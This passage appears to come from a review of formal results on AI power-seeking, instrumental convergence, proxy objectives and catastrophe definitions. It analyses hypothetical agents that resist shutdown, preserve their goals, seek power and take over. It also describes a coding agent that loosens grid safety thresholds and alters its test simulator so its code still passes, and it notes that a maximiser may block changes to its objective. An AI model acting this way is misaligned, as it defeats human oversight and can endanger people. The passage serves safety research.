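*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses some of this by dropping the assumption of optimality. It assumes instead that the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting such as its reward function can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot picks at random among the end states with a reward of at least 5. Over the 24 arrangements, it still ends up on the right three quarters of the time, as does a robot that looks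 for the lowest reward. Both robots distinguish between end states only by their rewards, so each ends up at A in a quarter of cases. They tend to go right because more of the end states are there, which requires neither ambition nor competence. Turner has since said that he finds the focus on optimal policies misleading and considers this later result more relevant to realistic agents.

### How far random desires take us

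Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that its desires are chosen at random. Every possible world has the same expected appeal to Sia. Each world is as likely to be above that level by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one act is to keep calculating pi and the other is to take a break and turn humanity into computers. Gallow lets Sia's desires cover acts as well as their results, so Sia might dislike the interruption itself.

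Some biases appear when there are more acts or more steps. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, at least if its desires follow a bell curve. The value of an act with many possible results is an average of how much Sia likes each one, so the act is less likely to be the best or the worst. In Gallow's example, Sia's probabilities of choosing three such acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, from the one that leaves the least to chance to the one that leaves the most. Gallow sees no general link between this bias and gaining resources or technology. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't be sure how it would use the added intelligence.

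Sia also tends to keep its choices open. Suppose there are four prizes, one a day, and the game ends as soon as Sia takes one. If its liking for each prize comes from the same distribution, it passes up the first prize with probability 3/4. Gallow accepts this result, which uses the same mathematics as the fork, but questions whether more choices mean more safety or more power. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so Sia will probably play. The example shows that a bias towards choices is different from a wish to survive, though it is artificial, because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to decide, whereas staying alive normally brings more choices.

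Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will have to choose between *a* and *b*. If it keeps its present desires, it will take whichever it likes better, but if it changes them, it will certainly take *a*. Keeping its desires therefore gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third, *a* with new desires. If the appeal of each outcome comes from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3.

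*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) objects that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what its goals require. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but it matters less for predicting what a maximiser will do, because a maximiser decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one, as in Hibbard's proof about self-modification.

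Gallow also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Similarly, a bias in favour of exterminating humanity over dancing the Macarena would be little evidence of how likely extermination is.

### When more power is always worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems assume too much about how agents value things and about the environments they face. Tarsney instead models an agent that moves through a finite decision tree and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. At any point, the agent can still bring about some set of lotteries over outcomes,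 and it has more power when that set is wider.

A random agent, for Tarsney, gets its utility function from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. A kind of power can then be a convergent goal in three senses. It is weakly convergent if a random agent with two options is at least as likely to take the one with more power, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution of this sort. Tarsney tests four kinds of power:

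| Option X gives more power than option Y if | Strongest sense that holds |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| From any lottery that Y offers, X also lets the agent shift a little probability in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers and others too, after some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| X lets the agent shift probability in every direction, after some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

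Gallow warned that some definitions of power make the thesis true but empty. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but free birthday candles are useful too, and nobody expects superintelligent robots to wield them. Tarsney answers that the results also show what agents will give up for power. For the kind of power in the second row, any random agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome. The first row covers survival, since an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if someone had destroyed it. It also covers free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

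But real options seldom line up so neatly. Most choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes. With a veto, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. Which is worth more depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

| The agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
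|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney uses a case of this kind to prove that no ranking of all possible options by power can predict what random agents will choose. If a ranking leaves two options uncompared, we need to know something about the agent's utility function to predict which it will choose.

The gaps matter less when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is worth more to any maximiser, and near-absolute power is worth almost as much. Whether to try for it still depends on the alternatives. Suppose the agent's utilities run from 0 to 1, absolute power is worth 1, and a failed attempt would leave the agent with 0.1. If it expects 0.6 without trying, it should try only if the chance of success is above 56 per cent. If it expects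 0.95, the chance has to be above 94 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about AIs in a crowded world like ours, where nobody can get close to it and trying is dangerous.

Tarsney remarks, in discussing the difference between "more likely" and "likely", that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be plenty to worry about. That seems right, but it is a reason to worry about the risk rather than support for Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

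An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other, one person's power limits another's. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues have a formal account of when an agent that seeks power will also take it from others.

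### Whether the thesis supports a catastrophe

Even an AI that seeks power at other people's expense might stop well short of taking over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something to the point where success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even if escape were certain.

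The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs will seek power. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is likely but harmless. For example, an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but to cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment or value something else enough to outweigh it. Russell imagines a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it and explained why. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on a vast range of human writing are unlikely to follow instructions so literally.

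A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent with access to real laboratories would do. The answer does suggest that an advanced AI would understand the instruction but, as in the argument over smiling faces, understanding it doesn't mean the AI would have the right goal.

Another of Thorstad's objections to the theorem about optimal policies is that it mostly concerns shutdown. An AI could resist shutdown so that it could go on saving whales, and the theorem doesn't show that its goals would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from keeping options open to taking everybody's resources.

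Another objection is that a designer could apparently reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the left path at the fork led to ten such states instead of one, and we drew all the rewards independently, the robot would go left with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

If this worked, the threat would be easy to remove. It is much more plausible that it wouldn't work, because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as more or less the same. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. But that doesn't show that shutdown is attractive. If the robot values every state in Dreamland equally, the left path is worth no more than a single end state, and the figure for the right path is again 3/4. The example shows that this figure depends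 on which differences between outcomes an agent cares about, which can't be determined from the environment alone.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had argued that alignment may well fail, had already accepted part of this criticism in their December 2025 replies to critics. They agree that AIs, like most countries, might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They also agree that the usual arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals, so they suggest assuming more about its circumstances. A wish for survival or power is more likely to end in catastrophe if people keep destroying AIs and replacing them with better models, take the proceeds of their work and frustrate most of their goals.

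Cappelen and colleagues' estimate has three parts: the chance that an AI seeks power, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of a catastrophe if both happen. They say that this only has to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points, because they have other reasons for concern. This is a fair defence of their position, but it means giving up the idea that convergence alone makes catastrophe the default.

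### Goals that come from training

All these results treat an agent's goals as a random draw or count every arrangement of its rewards equally. Developers instead pick a reward function for a purpose, and training then shapes what the agent pursues. Gallow mentions the worry that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing, but sets it aside. Tarsney doesn't defend the assumption of random goals either.

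Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that counting utility functions doesn't show how a particular agent will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways of assigning the values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the original person any more likely to commit one. The number of bad assignments is evidence about an AI only if its training could easily have produced them.

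In the fork, suppose A is a safe shutdown and training gives A the highest reward nine times out of ten. When training fails, it arranges the rewards at random. The robot then goes right in 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5 per cent of cases. The theorem correctly describes what happens when training fails, but not how often it fails. The 3/4 would also change if training tended to fail in a particular direction.

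In a footnote to one version of their paper, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, Turner and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They think this is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others. The assumption is false for the agent that hoarded shields.

Retargetability narrows the gap a little, since it can apply to the whole process of choosing a reward function and training an agent on it. If changing the reward could send the trained agent to B, C or D as easily as to A, most settings lead to B, C or D. But developers look for settings that lead to the outcome they want rather than choosing at random, and a process that is easy to retarget may be easier to aim at that outcome.

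Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. If so, the relevant reward functions are the ones designers might choose by mistake. Most of those will be close to what the designers wanted, so a random arrangement of rewards is a poor model of them.

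## How a slightly wrong objective leads to harm

Russell argued that optimisers tend to push whatever their objective leaves out to extreme values. Several theorems describe when this causes harm and how severe the harm is.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people want more of. The true objective rises with every attribute, but the agent's proxy objective depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and limited resources prevent the agent from raising all of them at once. The agent moves gradually through the states its resources allow, increasing the proxy as far as possible.

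The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the agent settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the agent would not have settled yet.

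For example, a council has 10 units of money to split between roads, *x*, and hospitals, *y*. Its true objective is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. The council gives an AI control of the budget and tells it to maximise *x*.

| Roads (x, the proxy) | Hospitals (y) | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
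| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The AI helps at first, because the council was spending too little on roads. The even split is the best possible budget, but the proxy keeps rising beyond it. Once the AI has moved 6 units, it has cancelled out all the good it did. After that, the harm can grow without limit, because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when this happens in general. The condition is that, for every score, the set of feasible states with at least that score on the true objective is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or undesirable. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy can drive the true objective below any given level,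 provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. (The example fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are ln *x* and ln *y*, which can fall without limit, unlike *x* and *y* themselves.) If the condition fails, an agent can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while the true score keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in the true objective per unit of cost. In the example, the sensitivity is 1/x for roads and 1/y for hospitals. The condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to value and cost, each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and the cost of raising each attribute never becomes negligible.

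They also model a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. In their simulation, the total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy covers. The best total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 of each attribute it covers and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1, so the loss is limited to about 29% of the best total.

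### Whether there is a floor

Sven Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition doesn't guarantee harm, because the lowest possible values may be fairly high. Suppose the law requires the council to spend at least 1 unit on hospitals. The AI then stops at 9 for roads and 1 for hospitals, with a true score of 2.20, which is worse than the even split. But if the council had previously spent only 2 on each service and wasted the rest, its score would have risen from 1.39.

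Neth's other objection is that the condition excludes cases where the harm is obvious. The condition can never hold if there is a limit to how low utility can go. For example, the function xy/(1 + xy) ranks every budget in the same order as ln x + ln y but never falls below 0, so the condition fails. Yet the AI still lowers the council's utility from 0.96 at the even split to 0.09 when *y* is 0.01.

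Neth suggests replacing compactness with the Actual Balance condition. This condition requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. When it holds, the first theorem implies that an agent that settles will leave things worse than it found them. With the legal minimum in place, the condition holds for a council that starts with the even split, because no budget with *y* at 1 scores above 2.20. It fails for the wasteful council.

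Actual Balance is the more useful condition in practice because people can discuss whether it holds without knowing the whole true objective. The question is whether we would be worse off than today if the thing we left out fell as low as it can go. But the condition concerns only the state the agent ends up in. Neither it nor compactness indicates how long the decline would take, and an agent that people switch off early may do only good.

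### When the proxy counts everything but weighs it wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective may lead to harm even if it includes every attribute people care about. In the paper's model, the proxy objective rises with each attribute but can trade one for another at the wrong rate.

Suppose the council tells the AI to maximise x + 0.9y. Hospitals now count almost as much as roads, but moving a unit from hospitals to roads still raises the total by 0.1, so the AI moves every unit. The result is the same as if the proxy had left hospitals out.

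Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds where every attribute has upper and lower limits. A state is efficient if nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. For any efficient state, however bad, some proxy that counts every attribute ranks it highest. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxies of this kind would have it give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The agent at least wastes nothing, since it always ends up in an efficient state. It can reach the very worst state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues describe as "not terribly natural".

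Errors of similar size in the weights can do very different amounts of damage. An AI that maximises 1.1 × ln x + ln y overvalues roads by about as much as one that maximises x + 0.9y, but it spends 5.24 on roads and 4.76 on hospitals, and its true score is only 0.002 below the maximum. This proxy keeps the diminishing returns, so beyond that split, moving more money to roads lowers the proxy score. Under x + 0.9y, each unit moved from hospitals to roads raises the proxy score by the same amount, however little the hospitals have left.

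### Errors that the training data rarely show

Developers often fit a reward model to people's judgements instead of writing the proxy by hand. They can check how often the model is wrong on data similar to its training data, but a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong in some cases. The agent looks for whatever the model scores highest, which may be something that rarely appeared in training. As the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) states, low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result.

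Cross and colleagues illustrate such an error with a railway junction, where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching:

| What the trains do | True value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four and chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, so an agent that was wrong about only one would have an error rate below one in a million, but it would still choose that setting every time if it gave it the highest value. Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no state perfect, any error rate that allows even one mistake also allows a proxy that leads the agent to choose the worst state. When people do consider some states perfect, the agent has to be wrong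 about all of those as well as the worst state, so the error rate can be higher without allowing such a proxy.

They also prove a version for worlds that vary continuously. A developer can require the proxy to stay within any tolerance of the true value, with any probability short of certainty, and some proxy will still pass the test but lead to the worst possible state as the agent becomes more powerful. They build such a proxy by adding a spike to the true value function at its lowest point. The spike is an unforeseen maximum, so narrow that random samples almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

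The theorem proves only that such a spike can exist, and training may be very unlikely to produce one. Cross and colleagues accept this, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing which wrong functions training tends to produce. They suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the estimate then depends on what counts as simple. The theorem still implies that a low error rate alone can't show that a proxy is safe to maximise.

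### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund et al.) argues that a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe under virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. The paper contrasts such objectives with ones that score actions directly, for example by rewarding an agent for doing what a person would do.

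In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer power cuts, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could change the proxy to prevent this failure, but the researchers think there are too many possible failures to list.

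To define a catastrophe, they compare an agent with two others:

- An uninformed policy is one chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective, such as the output of an untrained neural network. The best expected true score of any such policy is V₀. It is useless but mostly harmless.
- An uninformed reward function also contains no information about either. Here, though, the agent knows its environment perfectly and pursues this arbitrary goal with full skill. Marklund and colleagues expect its true score to be close to zero, far below V₀.

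Anything below the safety threshold, V†, counts as catastrophic. The threshold must be at least ε and at most V₀, where ε is the average true score under the best uninformed reward function plus half its standard deviation.

The last ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. The designer doesn't know what the environment will allow, so the theorem uses the average over possible environments, the expected attainability. Let *p* be the highest expected attainability of any outcome. If the agent's expected true score is at least V†, then

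bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(ε))

The left side is the information that the proxy contains about the true objective. The KL term measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability ε:

KL = V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))

If the threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, this is 0.5 × 8.97 − 0.5 × 1.00, or about 4 bits.

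Dividing by *p* can turn those 4 bits into an enormous number. Marklund and colleagues explain why with a simplified case. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to fix the proxy before anybody knows which. The agent will then take the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. To be safe half the time, the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in about half of the groups. Because good outcomes are rare, this takes an average of 4 bits of information about each group.

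An attainability of one in a million therefore gives about 4 million bits (half a megabyte), and one in a trillion gives about 4 trillion bits (500 gigabytes). If designers collected this information by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes, each answer would supply at most one bit. The first case would need at least about four million answers, which is a large but feasible survey, while the second would need about 500 answers from every person alive.

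The strength of the result therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues offer only an illustration, suggesting that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices aren't attainable. Even the first figure requires good outcomes to be extraordinarily rare. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and with a threshold of 0.5, the KL term reaches that size only if ε is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Such a small ε may be reasonable if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, but much less so if it is something people would recognise as a distinct result, such as a blackout.

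### Assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one blackout is bad would give no information about whether a blackout that started a minute later is also bad. Real preferences are correlated across similar outcomes, and reward models are useful largely because they generalise from one case to others.

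Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem. They group outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps the same form, except that *p* is now the highest expected attainability of any cell. The agent only has to reach some outcome in the cell, which may be far easier than reaching a particular one. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent. If no cell has a higher chance, the bound falls from about 4,000 bits to about 6.

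They reply that generalisation is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If this always holds within a cell, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't shrink. They call this an extreme assumption. The truth probably lies between the two cases, and the bound could be anything from trivial to prohibitive. The second theorem also doesn't allow for people learning about one cell from another, though a principle such as "don't kill anyone" covers a vast number of otherwise different outcomes.

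The bound also assumes no connection between which outcomes are attainable and what people prefer. But people have long worked to make good outcomes easier to reach and bad ones harder, for instance by locking up dangerous chemicals. A superintelligent agent might get past most of those obstacles, but some connection would probably remain.

Finally, the designer has to choose the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and can't revise it later. This is why the proxy has to rank outcomes in so many groups that will never matter. If the designer could wait to see which group was attainable, 4 bits might be enough. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want by asking questions and receiving feedback. They also note that developers often train a system for a limited time, then deploy it without further learning. Such a system isn't explicitly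 maximising anything, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

These assumptions make the theorem much narrower than the paper's claim that its results cover any objective from a modern AI development pipeline. The theorem still gives a precise reason why a fixed proxy gets harder to write as the range of situations grows.

### Stopping early and changing the proxy

A bad proxy can still be useful to an agent that doesn't push it too far. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that gains by raising its proxy score but pays a penalty for straying from the uninformed policies. The pressure to optimise, λ, sets how much the proxy score counts against the penalty. The best compromise is to choose each policy with a probability proportional to

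e^(λ × proxy score)

if the agent would otherwise pick among the policies at random. Cross and colleagues use the same formula as one of their examples of an optimiser.

Suppose there are a million policies. A thousand are good, scoring 0.9 on both the proxy and the true objective. One is terrible, scoring 0 on the true objective but 1 on the proxy. The rest score 0.5 on both.

| Pressure to optimise (λ) | Expected true score |
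|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

Under moderate optimization pressure, the agent usually picks a good policy, because there are a thousand good policies and only one terrible one. As the pressure becomes heavy, the agent almost always picks the terrible policy, because it scores 1 and the good ones score 0.9.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some positive amount of pressure beats the best uninformed policy. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually do. Their proof uses a proxy made of random noise plus a faint copy of the true objective. Under light enough pressure, the effects of the noise cancel out on average and the faint signal still helps.

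But the gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is safe. In the example, a designer who could see only proxy scores would see them keep rising to λ = 100 and beyond. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Developers already apply practical limits by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour or by ending training early.

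Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. If it used the top 0.1 per cent in the example, it would choose among 999 good policies and the terrible one, for an expected true score of about 0.90. It would still have a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each time it chose, or a higher chance if more of the top policies were bad.

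Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider changing the proxy while the agent works. The designer starts with the attributes that have the highest sensitivity. With 2 units for roads and 8 for hospitals, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.125, so the designer tells the agent to build roads. Each step improves the true score until the resources are split evenly and the sensitivities are equal, at which point the designer should stop the agent. This improvement is guaranteed only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent might cut hospital spending sharply for a negligible gain in roads, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

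A designer can also have the agent hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. A designer who combines the two methods can reach the best possible state. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent holds all the others constant.

These results support continued human control over a system's objective, but exercising that control is hard. A designer who couldn't list every attribute at the start has to know which ones matter most at each moment, or get the agent to protect things nobody has described to it. The agent also has to let people change its proxy, which a maximiser may have reason to prevent.

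### What counts as a catastrophe

All these theorems depend on a measure of how bad a result is. Researchers often use how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. Marklund and colleagues object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this doesn't separate harm from missed opportunities. An agent that cured half of all diseases would fall well short of one that cured them all, but nobody would call it harmful.

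Some researchers also measure against the worst possible result. For example, Fluri and colleagues divide an agent's shortfall from the best result by the gap between the best and worst results. But the worst result is what a capable agent would achieve if it tried to do harm, whereas most people who worry about misaligned AI expect harm as a side effect. Marklund and colleagues compare such side effects to cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture.

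They propose measuring from the baseline value, the result with no agent, towards a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the expected true score of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. To make it precise, they use the probability distribution over such courses of events that has the shortest computer program. A result V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

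V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

So η is the share of the drop from the baseline to the orthogonal value that the agent has caused. Suppose the best possible result is worth 100, the baseline 10, the orthogonal value 0 and the worst possible result −1,000:

| Result | True score | Shortfall as a share of the gap from best to worst | Share of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value |
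|---|---|---|---|
| A very useful agent | 50 | 0.045 | None |
| No agent | 10 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Half of the baseline lost | 5 | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| All of the baseline lost | 0 | 0.091 | 1 |

The older measure gives nearly the same score to deploying no agent and to losing everything people have built, because the worst case is so extreme that all other differences are tiny by comparison.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A person has spent a long time building a city when an AI arrives to help. If every block in the world became random, the city would be gone and the world would almost certainly contain no buildings. It would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player hated, such as a city of giant spiders, which is closer to the worst case. A program for the random distribution needs only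 about 12 symbols, and Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could describe a good city or a horrible one.

The values can be calculated in a simpler example, where a single marker moves around a grid. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline is about 7.8. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good position that people had already reached, and 3.7 from the further progress they would make without the agent.

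This definition replaces the benchmark in the early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which was how well a highly competent agent would do with an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues now consider that benchmark problematic because it assumes what such an agent would do to the world. The criticism also affects how to interpret the bound on information, because ε came from the same benchmark. If competent agents with arbitrary goals did less damage than expected, ε would be larger and the designer would need fewer bits.

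Cross and colleagues define "catastrophic" differently. They call a proxy fully catastrophic only if it drives the true value to its lowest possible level as the agent becomes more powerful, and partly catastrophic if it drives the true value to or below some chosen level. These definitions suit their proofs, but someone still has to decide which level is bad enough, and an outcome at that level could be better than the outcome with no agent at all.

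The newer definition also has problems. The orthogonal value depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language, the shortest program could describe a perfect city. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect the value to be similar in all common languages. A more practical problem is that the definition applies to a design's expected score. With the values in the table, a design with a 99 per cent chance of scoring 100 and a 1 per cent chance of scoring 0 has an expected score of 99, so it doesn't count as catastrophic, even though it has a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything people have built.

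## Simulating an agent before it is built

Theorems about proxies cover whole classes of objectives, but a designer with one particular utility function wants to know what an agent would do with it. In 2012 Hibbard proposed finding out by simulation. A computer would learn a model of the world and run the proposed agent inside it, and people would study the results before letting the agent act in the real world. The idea draws partly on weather forecasting. According to MIRI, Hibbard is the principal author of Vis5D, a program that lets scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions and over time.

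### Learning a model of the world

The first part of the system is a learner that only watches. It gets a record, h₀, of actions and observations, and searches for the computer program *q* with the highest value of

P(h₀ | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits)

Here P(h₀ | q) is the probability that the program would produce the recorded observations, given the recorded actions. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, its probability of producing 1, 0, 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

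The other factor favours short explanations, because every extra bit divides a program's score by four. (If each bit only halved the score, the weights of all the programs would add up to infinity, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits.) A program that is 20 bits longer than another starts with about a trillionth of the shorter one's score. If the longer program predicts every observation with certainty, while the shorter one gives each a probability of 1/2, the longer program has the higher score from the 41st observation onward.

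Hibbard proves in a companion paper that this search always finishes (Proposition 1). One possible program lists the recorded observations and plays them back. If it has *n* bits, it scores 4⁻ⁿ, because it reproduces the record with certainty. A longer program can't score higher, since no probability exceeds 1, so the learner only has to check programs of up to *n* bits. By contrast, nobody can compute the mixture of worlds that AIXI uses. But a finite search can still be hopelessly long. If the playback program has 1,000 bits, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs to check.

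A record of people going about their lives would contain little about how the world responds to an AI, but letting the learner experiment could be dangerous. Hibbard suggests using surrogates instead: many separate AIs, each safe and about as intelligent as a human, whose conversations with people would add actions and responses to the record. The plan therefore assumes that somebody already knows how to make human-level AI safe.

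Proposition 2 is that the learner will report its model accurately and take no unintended actions. A program's score depends only on the program and the record, which is complete before the learner reports anything, so no report can improve the score. The learner also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report, so it can't plan around their reactions. Hibbard admits that this may look obvious but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle. The proof covers only a learner that does exactly this search, not a neural network trained to do the same job, which might pick up other aims during training.

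### Running the proposed agent

The designer gives the proposed agent a utility function u′ and a discount rate γ′, where the prime shows that they belong to the simulation. Hibbard's system then works as follows:

1. The agent uses the learned model to predict what each action would lead to, and takes the one with the highest expected utility.
2. The model responds with an observation, drawn at random with the probabilities that the model gives.
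3. The agent and the model keep taking turns until a fixed end date.
4. The system draws a matching history of the model's internal states, which covers events that the agent never saw.
5. The system repeats all this many times, since chance will make each run different.
6. When every run is complete, people look at the results.

Users could move around the simulated world as in Google Earth, go forwards and backwards in time, and compare several runs side by side. Icons would mark the people and objects the system recognised. The system would also calculate statistics, such as people's future wealth, health and intelligence. For example, the chief executive of Omniscience could test the goal "maximise profits" and see what happened to the customers.

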